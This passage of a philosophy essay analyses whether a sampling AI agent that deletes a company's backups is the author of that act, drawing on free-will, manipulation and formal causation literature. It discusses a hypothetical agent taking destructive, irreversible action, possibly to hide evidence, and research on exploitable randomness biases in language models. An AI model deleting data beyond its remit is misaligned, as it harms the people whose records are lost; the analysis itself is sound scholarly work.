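In these models, chance and choice are separate stages, but *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (Müller and Briegel, 2018) describes an agent in which chance operates at every step of deliberation. The agent uses projective simulation, a learning scheme that Briegel helped develop.

The agent's memory is a network of "clips", which are short fragments of remembered perceptions or actions. A perception activates one clip. The activation then moves at random from clip to clip, following a probability attached to each connection, until it leaves the network and triggers an action. The number of steps isn't fixed in advance. If the action brings a reward, the agent strengthens the connections along the path that led to it, which makes it more likely to take that path again. It can also vary or combine old clips to make new ones, including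 episodes that never happened, and it keeps using those that lead to rewards.

Müller and Briegel give the example of a cat on the floor beside a sunny desk where its owner is typing. The sight of the desk always activates a memory of lying in warm sunlight. The cat then either jumps onto the desk or goes on to a second memory, of getting attention by interrupting its owner. From the second memory it either jumps or goes on to a third, of its owner brushing it off the desk. From the third it either walks away or returns to the memory of sunlight. Each alternative has a probability of one half.

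In one pass through the three memories, the cat jumps with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, walks away with probability 1/8, and returns to the first memory with probability 1/8. Every pass has the same odds, so the cat eventually jumps with probability 6/7 and walks away with probability 1/7. It takes an average of 2.8 steps to jump and 4.4 to walk away. Experience can change these figures. If the chance of jumping from each of the first two memories fell to about 0.245, and the chance of walking away from the third rose to about 0.755, the cat would be equally likely to jump or walk away.

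Müller and Briegel claim that such an agent has free agency, as they say real cats and crows do. They don't claim that it has free will, which they connect with moral praise and blame. A free agent has to make a difference to what happens, vary its responses, learn from experience and act in ways that make sense for it. A cat acts as an agent when it sits on a keyboard, but not when it sheds hair on the carpet. Its owner may try to teach it to stay off the keyboard, but may brush it or change its diet to reduce the shedding.

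Müller and Briegel reply to the replay argument that in each run the cat follows a path of considerations, and its own past has shaped the odds of every step. Someone who records only the perception and the resulting action of each replay misses this path and sees two outcomes with fixed odds, much like the toss of a weighted coin. If the cat walks away, it does so because it remembered its owner brushing it off the desk. Müller and Briegel admit that nothing fully explains why the cat reached that memory instead of jumping sooner, but they deny that an explanation has to rule out every alternative.

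They also think van Inwagen neglects timing, a criticism Müller and Briegel (2016) had already made in *Stochastic libertarianism*. His replays make the two actions look like alternatives for the same moment, with the same past. But the cat's immediate alternative to jumping is to go on thinking. By the time it walks away, it has remembered something it had not remembered when it might have jumped.

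*Projective Simulation in Action* (Briegel and Müller, 2025) develops the model at book length and adds versions based on quantum mechanics. Briegel and Müller present agents as lasting physical things with active capacities, and indeterminism as a key resource for agency. They conclude that a coherent notion of agency is possible within modern science, though this doesn't necessarily settle how human agency works.

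### Testing the reply

The point about timing is the weaker part of the reply. Müller and Briegel themselves note that adding a connection from the sight of the desk straight to the third memory would let the cat either jump or walk away after two steps, making the two actions alternatives for the same moment. It seems very unlikely that this extra connection could stop the cat's actions from being its own.

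A change to the cloud-bill agent raises the same doubt. With best-of-16, the agent always acts after the sixteenth draw, so its possible actions are alternatives for the same moment. Suppose it instead draws one plan at a time and carries out the first whose predicted savings exceed a threshold. Plans B and C pass the threshold, and plan A does not. The agent now draws ten plans on average and deletes the backups in 10 percent of runs. The immediate alternative to deleting them is to draw again, as Müller and Briegel would want, but the deletion seems no more the agent's own than before. Van Inwagen could also begin his replays when the cat has reached its second memory. The cat would jump at once in half of them and go on thinking in the other half.

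The appeal to considerations is better, and in one way it suits a sample-and-select agent more than it suits the cat. The list of candidates and their scores explains why the agent deleted the backups rather than resizing machines. The cat's memories explain why it walked away, but not why it did that instead of jumping.

The agent does worse on learning. A cat whose owner keeps brushing it off the desk becomes less likely to jump. The cloud-bill agent has a frozen generator and a fixed rule, so destroying the backups doesn't change how likely it is to propose plan C again. Müller and Briegel say that free agents have to be learning agents, and this one doesn't meet that standard. Training did shape the generator's probabilities, but before deployment and for the designer's purposes. An agent that kept a record of past accidents and read it before proposing plans would come closer to meeting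 it.

Meeting Müller and Briegel's standard would not settle whether Alice deserves praise for telling the truth, which was van Inwagen's original question. They take no position on whether moral praise and blame require something more.

### Language models that try to be random

In the cloud-bill agent, the language model only supplies probabilities, and separate software makes the random draw. A designer could instead ask the model to choose at random, for instance by telling it to propose each of three plans equally often. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* and found that even strong models follow them badly.

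The researchers asked models for one value at a time, such as a whole number from 0 to 9 with every number equally likely. They repeated each request many times (1,024 in the plotted results) and used standard statistical tests to compare the answers with the target distribution. In the main comparison, they tested each of four Qwen and Gemini models on three distributions. The best result had a p-value of about 10^−42, so a working sampler would almost never miss the target by that much. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem, and very high temperatures led to malformed answers.

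Some of the biases came from the wording of the request. The models favoured up when Gu and colleagues listed the options as left, right, up, down and fire, but favoured left and right when the list began with up and down. Later training may also make the biases worse. A reasoning version of OLMo 3 put 69 percent of its probability on the number 3, while the base version put no more than 14 percent on any number.

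Gu and colleagues also tested how much such a bias could help an attacker. A model had to inspect one of four servers on each request, and the prompt told it to select each server equally often so that an attacker could not exploit any pattern. An attacker who learns the pattern will target the server that the model inspects least. This attack succeeds 75 percent of the time if the model selects evenly. It would have succeeded 96.6 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which each inspected one of the servers about once in a thousand requests.

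Strong models did much better when someone else supplied the randomness. According to Gu and colleagues, they can convert a random seed in the prompt into a sample from the target distribution, though they can fail when the conversion is complicated. They can also run a simple pseudo-random generator step by step if given its code and a seed, but this takes too much computation for repeated use. Other researchers are trying to improve sampling without outside tools. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a prompting method, based on two seeds and explicit arithmetic, that had the smallest measured error in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution.

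These failures don't affect the arithmetic of best-of-n, which requires independent draws but no particular target. But an operator who writes "suggest deleting backups only once in a thousand tries" can't count on getting that rate. Asking for all sixteen plans in a single reply is also risky. When Gu and colleagues showed a model all its earlier picks, it tended to avoid the most recent ones. A generator that avoided repeating plan A in this way might produce plan C more often than independent draws would.

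The experiments also make it harder to blame an action on bad luck. If a generator proposes deletion far more often than its instructions allow, each draw is still luck, but training and the wording of the prompt produced the high rate, which repeated sampling can reveal.

### Where the random numbers come from

The model's part in the deletion is the same whether the random draw happens inside or outside it. Müller and Briegel contrast their agent, whose random steps are part of its memory, with an agent at the mercy of outside randomness. But the sampler's random number contains nothing about backups. It has an effect only because the model has given deletion a certain share of the probability, and with different shares the same number would produce a different plan. If the designer moved the random number generator onto the model's chip, or into the model's prompt as a seed, the model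 would still set the shares and the number would still determine which option was selected. Whether we call the draw internal depends on whether "the agent" means the language model or the whole program, and that choice of words changes nothing about the deletion.

The replay argument fails at step 1 for most agents, because they use pseudo-random numbers and an exact replay repeats the seed. This would not persuade van Inwagen that the deletion was up to the agent, because his consequence argument covers that case. According to this argument, which develops the first half of the dilemma that Doyle describes, the distant past and the laws of nature are not up to us, so neither are the acts that follow from them.

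If the operator replaced the pseudo-random generator with a source of physical noise, van Inwagen would need a different argument, but the agent would still delete the backups in 14.9 percent of runs. Müller and Briegel are convinced that free agency is incompatible with determinism, and they add that pseudo-random numbers would rule out straightforward quantum versions of their model. Still, it would be odd if the authorship of the deletion depended on a component that the operator could replace without noticeably changing what the agent does.

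Whether someone can foresee the numbers matters much more. An operator with a copy of the system could try one seed after another until one led to deletion, which would take about seven tries on average. If the operator then ran the real agent with that seed, the deletion would be the operator's own choice, even though the sixteen candidates would look as random as ever.

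## Whose standard the scoring rule expresses

An operator who searches for a seed that leads to deletion has that deletion in mind, whereas the designer of the savings rule usually has no particular plan in mind and decides only how the agent will rank the plans it samples. If an action belongs to whoever's standard selected it, then the deletion belongs to whoever owns the rule. The designer is the obvious owner, having written the rule, but people also get their standards largely from parents and teachers, and we don't usually credit parents with what their adult children do.

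### What makes a standard one's own

Harry Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. When he takes the drug, he acts on a motive he doesn't identify with. Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it should determine which motives the person identifies with. He appealed instead to values, meaning what someone judges worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket while seeing nothing good in it. If he did, his action would not come from his values.

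Watson's account fits the cloud-bill agent well. No matter how often the generator proposes resizing machines, the agent never carries out a plan that it ranks second, so it never gives in to temptation. But Watson's values are judgments of worth, and a savings formula only adds up dollars. Frankfurt's account fits less well, because the agent has no attitude towards its own rule.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold a person responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. People make the mechanism their own as they grow up, by learning that their choices affect the world and that others can fairly praise or blame them for the results. The cloud-bill agent has never learned this, and it responds to only one kind of reason. It would drop plan C if deleting the backups saved less money, but not if the backups were the only copies.

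### Plum and Ernie

On all three accounts, a person can own standards that other people gave her. Two well-known arguments are meant to cast doubt on this. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Derk Pereboom describes Plum, who is considering whether to kill White. Just before Plum starts to reason, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which ensures that he decides to kill White. Plum often reasons selfishly anyway, his desire to kill conforms to his second-order desires, and he sometimes lets moral reasons win. He also responds to circumstances. The neuroscientists add 15 units of egoism, the least that will work, but they would have needed 16 if Plum had just heard about a large pay rise. Pereboom's intuition is that Plum is not responsible.

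That is the first of four cases. In the second, the neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life so that he will later kill White. In the third, a selfish society instils the same tendencies in him. In the fourth, he acquires them in an ordinary deterministic world where nobody manipulates him. Pereboom argues that no difference between neighbouring cases affects responsibility, so if Plum is not responsible in the first case, he is not responsible in the last. Fischer replies that Plum doesn't own the mechanism in the first case. Pereboom answers that a bad smell or a home team's defeat also changes how people behave, and that nobody thinks this stops them from owning their reasoning.

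Alfred Mele's zygote argument has a single designer, Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Using her knowledge of the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, she creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie deliberates as well as anyone else. Many people still think he isn't responsible, but then it is hard to say why Bernie, who is just like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way, would be. The cloud-bill agent is more like Ernie than like Plum in the first case, because it had no earlier standards for anyone to interfere with.

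Some compatibilists accept that Plum and Ernie are responsible. Frankfurt held that how freely someone acts does not depend on where the conditions that led to the choice came from. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, defends a "hard-line" reply of this kind. De Marco and Cyr explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that McKenna runs Pereboom's argument backwards. He starts with the fourth case, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, and carries that open-mindedness back to the first. List similarly points out that courts don't require defendants to have controlled the whole formation of their characters. If they did, nobody would be legally responsible. Moore objects that hard-line replies put too much weight on facts internal to the agent's perspective.

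The hard-line reply removes the objection that the cloud-bill agent can't be an author because somebody else installed its rule. But compatibilists think Plum is responsible because of the capacities he has when he acts, including some ability to regulate himself by moral reasons. The agent has no such ability, wherever its rule came from, so the reply does little to show that it is an author.

### A designer who doesn't know which act will follow

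Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do, whereas the designer of the savings rule knows at most the odds. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, think this kind of difference is crucial. They argue that nobody in a universe like ours could have Diana's knowledge, because nothing travels faster than light, so events too distant for her to know about could still affect Ernie before he acts. They also consider a "Lucky Diana", who alters a zygote to see what happens and discovers thirty years later that the resulting person has stolen a wallet. In their view she has not manipulated him, because she couldn't have formed an effective intention about the theft. By the same reasoning, the designer hasn't manipulated the agent into deleting the backups.

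(Software is a partial exception to their argument. They allow that people can make good predictions over short periods in fairly closed systems, and a seeded program running on a copy of its data is about as closed as a system gets. The operator who tries out seeds is closer to being Diana than any neuroscientist is likely to come with a human being.)

An agent may not be the author of its action even if its designer is not a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, start from Mele's story of Sally, a very kind woman. Psychologists replace her values overnight with those of a killer, and the next day she murders a neighbour. In one variation, an incompetent surgeon tries the same thing on a woman called Nelida and succeeds by luck; most of his other patients later die on the operating table. In another, an electromagnetic storm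 makes the change to a woman's values, and there is no manipulator. Anyone who excuses Sally will probably excuse these two women too. The surgeon's lack of skill may weaken the claim that he planned the murder, but it doesn't make the implanted values any more Nelida's own.

Adding chance to the choice doesn't seem to help either. De Marco and Cyr's survey includes Paru, a kind woman who undergoes the same treatment as Sally in a world that isn't deterministic. She may kill one of her twin neighbours, kill the other or lose consciousness, and nothing settles in advance which will happen. She kills one of them. Paru is the character most like the cloud-bill agent, because someone else installed her standard and chance affected which act followed. If we don't blame her, the randomness of the draws is a poor reason to consider the agent the author.

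The number of draws gives another reason to doubt that the designer's uncertainty makes the system the author. At 16 draws, even a designer who knows the settings can't tell whether a given run will end in deletion. At 1,000 draws, the agent would delete the backups in all but about 4 runs in 100,000, so the designer could be practically certain. If authorship depended on the designer's uncertainty, the system would be the author at 16 draws but not at 1,000, although it would apply the same rule in the same way.

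An account of causation could make this result look less odd. In *Defeating manipulation arguments*, Deery and Nahmias argue roughly that the source of an action is whatever factor, inside or outside the agent, predicts it most reliably when other things change. At 16 draws, the designer's ranking predicts deletion poorly and the agent's selected plan predicts it perfectly, so the source appears to be inside the agent. At 1,000 draws, the ranking predicts deletion almost as well as the plan does. But Deery and Nahmias also require the source to lie in the capacities that compatibilists think sufficient for free will, and the top entry in a sorted list is not such a capacity.

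The uncertainty makes the designer a gambler, but unlike a roulette player, the designer decided which plan would win if it came up. Only whether it came up was left to chance. The designer is therefore the author of the standard in every run, including those in which nobody could have foreseen the plan.

The designer would also be in a poor position to blame the agent. Patrick Todd imagines God designing a world in which Ernie will commit a murder, and asks whether God could then blame Ernie. Such blame seems wrong even to some people who are unsure whether Ernie is blameworthy. Similarly, a designer who complained that the agent had considered only money would be complaining about the formula they wrote.

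### Written, learned and revisable rules

The argument so far concerns a rule the designer wrote by hand. The designer could instead train the rule on managers' ratings of past plans, or let the agent revise it after criticism. One account of ownership has much weaker requirements than the others, so a fixed rule is most likely to satisfy that one.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, requires only that an agent own the mechanism that leads to its action, which it comes to do by learning. The agent does not need reasons or intentions. Räz uses projective simulation, the scheme behind Müller and Briegel's cat. In his main example, a defender has to block an attacker who shows an arrow before each move. At first the defender goes left or right with equal probability, whatever the arrow. It earns a reward for each successful block and gradually learns what the arrows mean.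 When the attacker later reverses their meaning, one version of the defender drops from a success rate of over 90 percent to under 10 percent, and then recovers.

Räz doesn't count the defender's first moves as actions, because the designers chose its structure and its odds, and a random source picked the moves. After practice, the odds come from the defender's own history, and he is willing to call its moves very rudimentary actions. He doesn't say the same of a defender with the right responses wired in, one that always moves at random, or one wired to switch to the other response whenever one fails. The switching defender's behaviour depends on its past, but the designers decided beforehand how it would react to every possible past.

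By this criterion, the cloud-bill agent never gets beyond the first round, because it doesn't learn. If the designer let the generator learn from the results of its plans but kept the savings rule fixed, Räz could say that the agent had come to own its way of saving money. The defender's standard is fixed too, since its designers decided that blocking would earn a reward. A fixed rule can therefore be part of a mechanism that the agent largely owns, but the rule itself stays "up to the designers", as Räz puts it.

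The accounts give different verdicts on whether the system owns each kind of rule:

| What ownership requires | Written by hand | Learned from human ratings | Revisable after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson: the action flows from the agent's values | No, a formula makes no judgments of worth | Doubtful, the judgments are the raters' | Yes, if revisions rest on judgments of worth |
| Frankfurt: the agent endorses what moves it | No | No, the agent still has no view of its rule | Yes, if it endorses the rule it keeps |
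| Fischer and Ravizza: the agent has taken responsibility for a mechanism that responds to reasons | No | No, though it may respond to more reasons | Possibly, if it accepts criticism as fairly aimed at it |
| Räz: the agent acquired the mechanism by learning | No | Doubtful, it learned from verdicts, not from acting | Yes, if the designer didn't script the revisions |

A rule learned from ratings resembles Pereboom's third case, in which a whole society shapes Plum, while a handwritten rule is closer to the second. Nobody chose the learned rule's weights, so it may express a standard that nobody holds. Suppose the managers rated plans after reading short descriptions, and the trained rule came to give high scores to anything described as tidying up, though no manager thinks tidy wording justifies deleting backups. That doesn't make the standard the system's own. De Marco and Cyr also imagine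 psychologists who want to make Sally bake a pie for her neighbour and turn her into a murderer by mistake. Her new values aren't any more hers because nobody wanted her to have them. A learned rule can therefore leave an action with no author. This doesn't normally happen with a handwritten formula, because it expresses at least its writer's standard.

Räz emphasizes acting and seeing what happens, which suggests that a rule trained on the agent's own attempts is more the agent's own than one trained on other people's ratings of plans, though Räz doesn't discuss human ratings. Even when a rule is trained on the agent's attempts, someone else usually decides what counts as success.

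Revision after criticism makes the biggest difference, provided that it is more than obedience. An agent might rank deletion last after the operator complains about the lost backups. If the designer programmed it to demote any plan that attracts a complaint, it is no better than Räz's defender that switches whenever a response fails. One could test this with a bad complaint. If the storage provider objected that plan B was reducing its revenue, an agent that merely obeyed would demote plan B as well. An agent would be assessing the criticism if it accepted the first complaint because customers had lost their records and rejected the second because the provider's revenue was no reason to overpay. Its rule would then resemble the policies Michael Bratman has in mind, which people can re-examine and revise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

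One can still object that the designer gave the agent its way of assessing criticism, but people also learn theirs from others. Pereboom would accept the comparison and conclude that neither the agent nor people are responsible. A compatibilist who thinks people are responsible despite their upbringing needs some other reason to deny that the agent is, such as Keshet's claim that nothing means anything to it.

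An agent of this kind would also have something to lose if the designer overwrote a rule it had worked out through a year of criticism. What it did the next morning would again be the designer's doing, and its case would be much more like Sally's than the savings agent's would be. Nobody would say that the savings agent had suffered Sally's fate if the designer replaced its rule overnight, since it never had any ability to assess that rule.

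Ownership of this sort takes time to develop. The first deletion, before anyone had criticised the agent, would still express the standard the designer gave it. If the agent then learned that the backups had been the only copies, considered the complaint and kept the savings rule anyway, there would be much more reason to call the second deletion its own.

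## Formal tests of who caused and who intended the action

If we call that second deletion the agent's own, we assume we can tell what caused it and what the agent was trying to achieve. Computer scientists have written exact definitions of cause and intention, but each can be applied only after somebody has listed the variables and how they affect one another. We can try the definitions on one run of the cloud-bill agent, in which Plan C came up only on the eleventh of sixteen draws and the agent deleted the backups.

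### What caused the deletion

Under the but-for test, something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In this run, the backups would have survived if the designer had ranked deletion last, if the generator had never proposed deletion, if the operator had set n to 10, or if the seed had produced a list without plan C, so the ranking, the proposal, the value of n and the seed were all causes. The test needs a specific alternative, because setting n to 12 would not have saved the backups, and about 15 percent of other seeds would also have led to deletion. The operator's goal was probably a cause too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) develops a method for estimating what a language-model agent would have done, and with what results, if the user had asked for something else.

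The but-for test breaks down when something else would have produced the same outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her throw, but her throw is clearly what broke it. They use a definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, in which a group of events is an actual cause of an outcome if:

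- the events and the outcome both happened;
- changing the events would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other facts held as they actually were;
- no smaller part of the group would be enough.

Billy in fact didn't throw. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was the cause.

The agent can produce a similar case. Suppose plan C comes up on both the third and the eleventh draw. Changing either draw alone would not have saved the backups, so neither passes the but-for test. This happens in about 7 percent of the deletions with 16 draws and 42 percent of those with 100. Changing both would have saved the backups, so together they are an actual cause. But if the software always runs the earlier of two identical plans, and we add that detail to the model, the third draw is like Suzy and the eleventh like Billy, and only the third is a cause.

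Causes can also have degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for her has degree 1. If she wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each has degree 1/6. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found in experiments that this measure was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how people assign responsibility within groups.

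In the run with a single plan C, the rule, the generator, the number of draws and the seed all have degree 1. If five of the sixteen draws had been plan C, each of those five would have had degree 1/5, and the rule would still have had degree 1. So the degree of each such draw falls as the generator proposes deletion more often.

*AUDITA* (2026), which applies these degrees to records of several agents working together, points out that they needn't add up to one. It also counts omissions as possible causes, such as a halt command that somebody should have sent but didn't. The operator's failure to withhold permission to delete backups could therefore have degree 1 as well. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) does divide a fixed total. It gives each party a weight for its causal contribution and what it could reasonably foresee, and assigns the remainder to institutions.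 Because so many causes here have degree 1, the parties' weights have to differ mainly by what each could foresee.

Causation alone can't identify an author, because the seed has the same degree as the savings formula even though it has nothing to do with backups. People may even name the draw first, since the generator rarely draws plan C, while the rule is the same every night and so is easy to overlook. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causation that accounts for normality because it is known to affect what people call a cause.

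### What the agent intended

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first test whether someone intended an action. The person must have had at least two possible actions, and no other action can have had a higher expected utility, meaning its value averaged over what might happen. Someone having an epileptic seizure doesn't intend it, because nothing else was possible. If we treat predicted savings as the agent's utility, the agent intends plan C whenever its list also contains another plan. With a single draw, the list contains only one plan, so the agent never intends what it does. Counting the plans it might have drawn as possible actions would avoid this result, but the agent had no way to choose those plans.

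An agent can cause an outcome without intending it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

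Suppose the rule predicts monthly savings of $2,000 for plan A, $5,000 for plan B and $9,000 for plan C. We can guarantee each outcome of plan C under plan A and compare the scores:

| Outcome guaranteed under plan A | Score of A | Score of C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | Intended |
| Deletion of the backups | $11,000 | $9,000 | Intended, as a means |
| Loss of the data | $2,000 | $9,000 | Side effect |

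In the second row, plan A gets its own $2,000 plus the $9,000 saved by deleting the backups. In the third row, the guaranteed loss does not change plan A's score, because lost data does not count under the rule. Plan C would still win if a second copy kept the data safe.

The verdict on the lost data depends on treating deletion and loss as separate variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before reaching five others. The person who diverts it intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intends the death too if one variable covers both. They think a single variable is appropriate if the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Deleting the only copies of some records is hard to separate from losing them, so one could easily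 reach the opposite verdict on the agent. The savings formula doesn't determine which model to use.

If the rule rewards the loss itself, the test gives a different result even when the loss and the savings are separate variables. Suppose the company fears a lawsuit, and the designer adds $10,000 to the score of any plan that makes the records unrecoverable. Plan C now scores $19,000. Guaranteeing the loss alone raises plan B only to $15,000, and guaranteeing the savings alone raises it only to $9,000. Guaranteeing both raises it to $19,000, matching plan C, so the agent intended both. Ward and colleagues allow for such cases because people often have several reasons for an action, none of which would be enough alone.

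A bonus of one dollar would also make the loss count as intended, because plan C would score $9,001 and a rival with guaranteed savings only $9,000. But the agent would have deleted the backups without the bonus. If the rule also charged plan C $100 for carrying it out, the savings alone would be reason enough, and the loss would be a side effect again. A test this sensitive to small amounts is a poor guide to authorship unless the reward for the loss is large.

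Random sampling doesn't prevent an agent from intending its action. Ward and colleagues model a randomizing agent as having a private random seed, and ask what it intends under each value of the seed. By this test, the cloud-bill agent intends to delete the backups in the 14.9 percent of runs in which it deletes them. Ward and colleagues also follow Hal Ashton in requiring only that an intended result be foreseeable, not that it be likely.

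The two definitions disagree about whether an agent can intend an outcome it can't influence. Suppose the storage provider occasionally cancels the whole month's bill, whatever the agent does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended outcome to be the best one the action could lead to, so the agent would intend a bill of zero. Ward and colleagues consider this a mistake and count an outcome as intended only if the agent believes it can affect it.

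### Whose intention it is

These tests used the scoring rule's numbers as the agent's utility, but intention also depends on beliefs, and a formula has none. In an example from both papers, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Any beliefs the cloud-bill agent has are mostly in its generator, so any intention would have to belong to the whole system and not to the rule.

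The designer's own action was writing the rule. If a rule that refused to delete backups had been guaranteed to save as much money, the designer could just as well have written that one, so the designer intended the savings under Ward and colleagues' definition. A designer who never thought of the backups didn't intend their deletion, but an operator who searched for a seed that led to the deletion did intend it.

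*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that people who build randomness into a system remain culpable for the distribution they chose, though not for the particular output. Their culpability depends on what they knew, or should have known, about the system's rare bad results. Letting another model supply the reward signal doesn't break the chain of intent. Holding the designer culpable seems right if they knew that the generator proposed deletion once in a hundred draws. The paper also claims that when a system behaves unexpectedly in pursuit of a goal, whoever set the goal becomes more responsible for setting it. That is harder to accept, because if nobody could have expected the agent to delete backups, the designer is no more at fault for asking it to save money.

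An agent may also have more than one designer. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns a separate author of intent to the coordinating program, the language model and the tools, and treats the coordinating program as a proxy for its designer's intent. If the savings rule is part of that program, the intention to save money comes from the person who wrote it, not from the company that trained the model.

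"Intention" here may also be only an observer's description. Ward and colleagues give a second definition for observers who don't know a system's goals, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and switches only when it gains by switching. They admit that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. For example, a thermostat leaves the heating off when the room is already warm, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Keshet would call this derived intentionality, like a thermometer's.

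We learn nothing from applying the behavioural test to the savings formula that we couldn't learn by reading the formula. The test is more useful when the rule is learned from ratings. If such a rule still ranks plan C first when resizing machines would save just as much, savings alone don't explain the choice. Something else, such as a tidy-sounding description, may be responsible.

### Reasons that play no part in the selection

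The generator may include a reason in a plan even though the reason has no effect on the plan's score. Suppose plan C begins, "Delete the backups so that nobody can use them in the lawsuit," and the rule considers only predicted savings. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. Keeping evidence out of a lawsuit doesn't affect predicted savings, so the agent didn't select the plan for that purpose. Plan C would have won with the same score if the generator had written a harmless reason instead.

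The sentence may still have influenced the rest of the plan. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested how much one added sentence can redirect an agent choosing moves on a grid. The researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence that favoured its current first choice, favoured its current second choice, or named no move. The more probable the first choice was, the less susceptible the agent was to a sentence favouring the second (a correlation of −0.42). Susceptibility also fell as the reasoning went on, and controlling for this reduced the correlation to −0.18. A reason written at the start of a plan is therefore more likely to affect it than one added near the end, though a cloud-storage plan is much longer than a move on a grid.

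If the sentence about the lawsuit did lead the generator to add a command that overwrites the deleted files, there would be some case for saying that the generator intended to destroy evidence. The savings rule would still select the plan, and the deletion would serve a purpose that no person had and that played no part in the selection.

### Testing language models for intentions

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, now an old model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that it intended to get the user medical attention. In another test, they told GPT-4 to get the user to mention a banana, and said the user would do so only after saying "monkey". It first tried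 to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana", as expected if it intended the means as well as the end.

In a third example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user claimed to know already how to make it. Taken literally, the test gives the strange result that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The same problem could affect a test of the cloud-bill agent's generator. Telling the generator that somebody else will delete the backups anyway also draws its attention to them, so it might change its proposals for that reason alone.

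With 16 draws, two runs of the cloud-bill agent that differ only in their random seed end in different plans about half the time. An experimenter who compared one run before a change with one run after it would therefore often infer an intention that isn't there. The experimenter should score the same list of candidates both times to test the selection, and needs many draws to test the generator.

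It can also be hard to tell whether a language model's action has changed, because the same action can be worded in many ways. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compare high-level features of actions instead of tokens, and report more consistent results in text-based games and text generation. For the cloud-bill agent, one such feature would be whether a plan destroys data.

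*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a way to judge intention after an event. An investigator calculates an "intention quotient" and a measure of agency for what the agent did, then examines similar imagined scenarios until there is enough evidence for a conclusion or the search reaches a set limit. This guards against overinterpreting a single run, but the conclusion could depend on which scenarios count as similar.

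### Adding what people could foresee

Someone can be responsible for an outcome without intending it. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) requires three things for responsibility: the agent had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He treats responsibility as a precondition for blame. He assumes that an AI system has control whenever its program runs correctly, so he does not address the dispute about chance and control.

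Beckers rejects the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation because of cases like this one. Anna loads Ben's gun, but Ben doesn't fire, and Carl shoots the prisoner only because Ben held back. The definition counts Anna's loading of the gun as part of a cause of the death, although nobody fired that gun. Beckers instead requires a chain of steps from the action to the outcome, in which each step is a necessary part of some set of facts that was enough to produce the next. He also requires that some alternative action would not have led to the outcome along the same chain. In the run with a single plan C, both definitions count the designer's ranking and the operator's sixteen draws as causes.

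Beckers's condition on belief requires the agent to have believed that some alternative would make the outcome less likely or, if none would, that some alternative would make the agent less likely to be a cause of it. The second case covers a member of a firing squad who is certain that the others will shoot. The cloud-bill agent arguably meets the condition for the deletion, since plan A leaves the backups alone. It doesn't meet the condition for the data loss if nothing in the system estimates that loss. If the generator wrote that these were the only copies, the answer depends on whether the generator's belief counts as the agent's when the rule doesn't use it.

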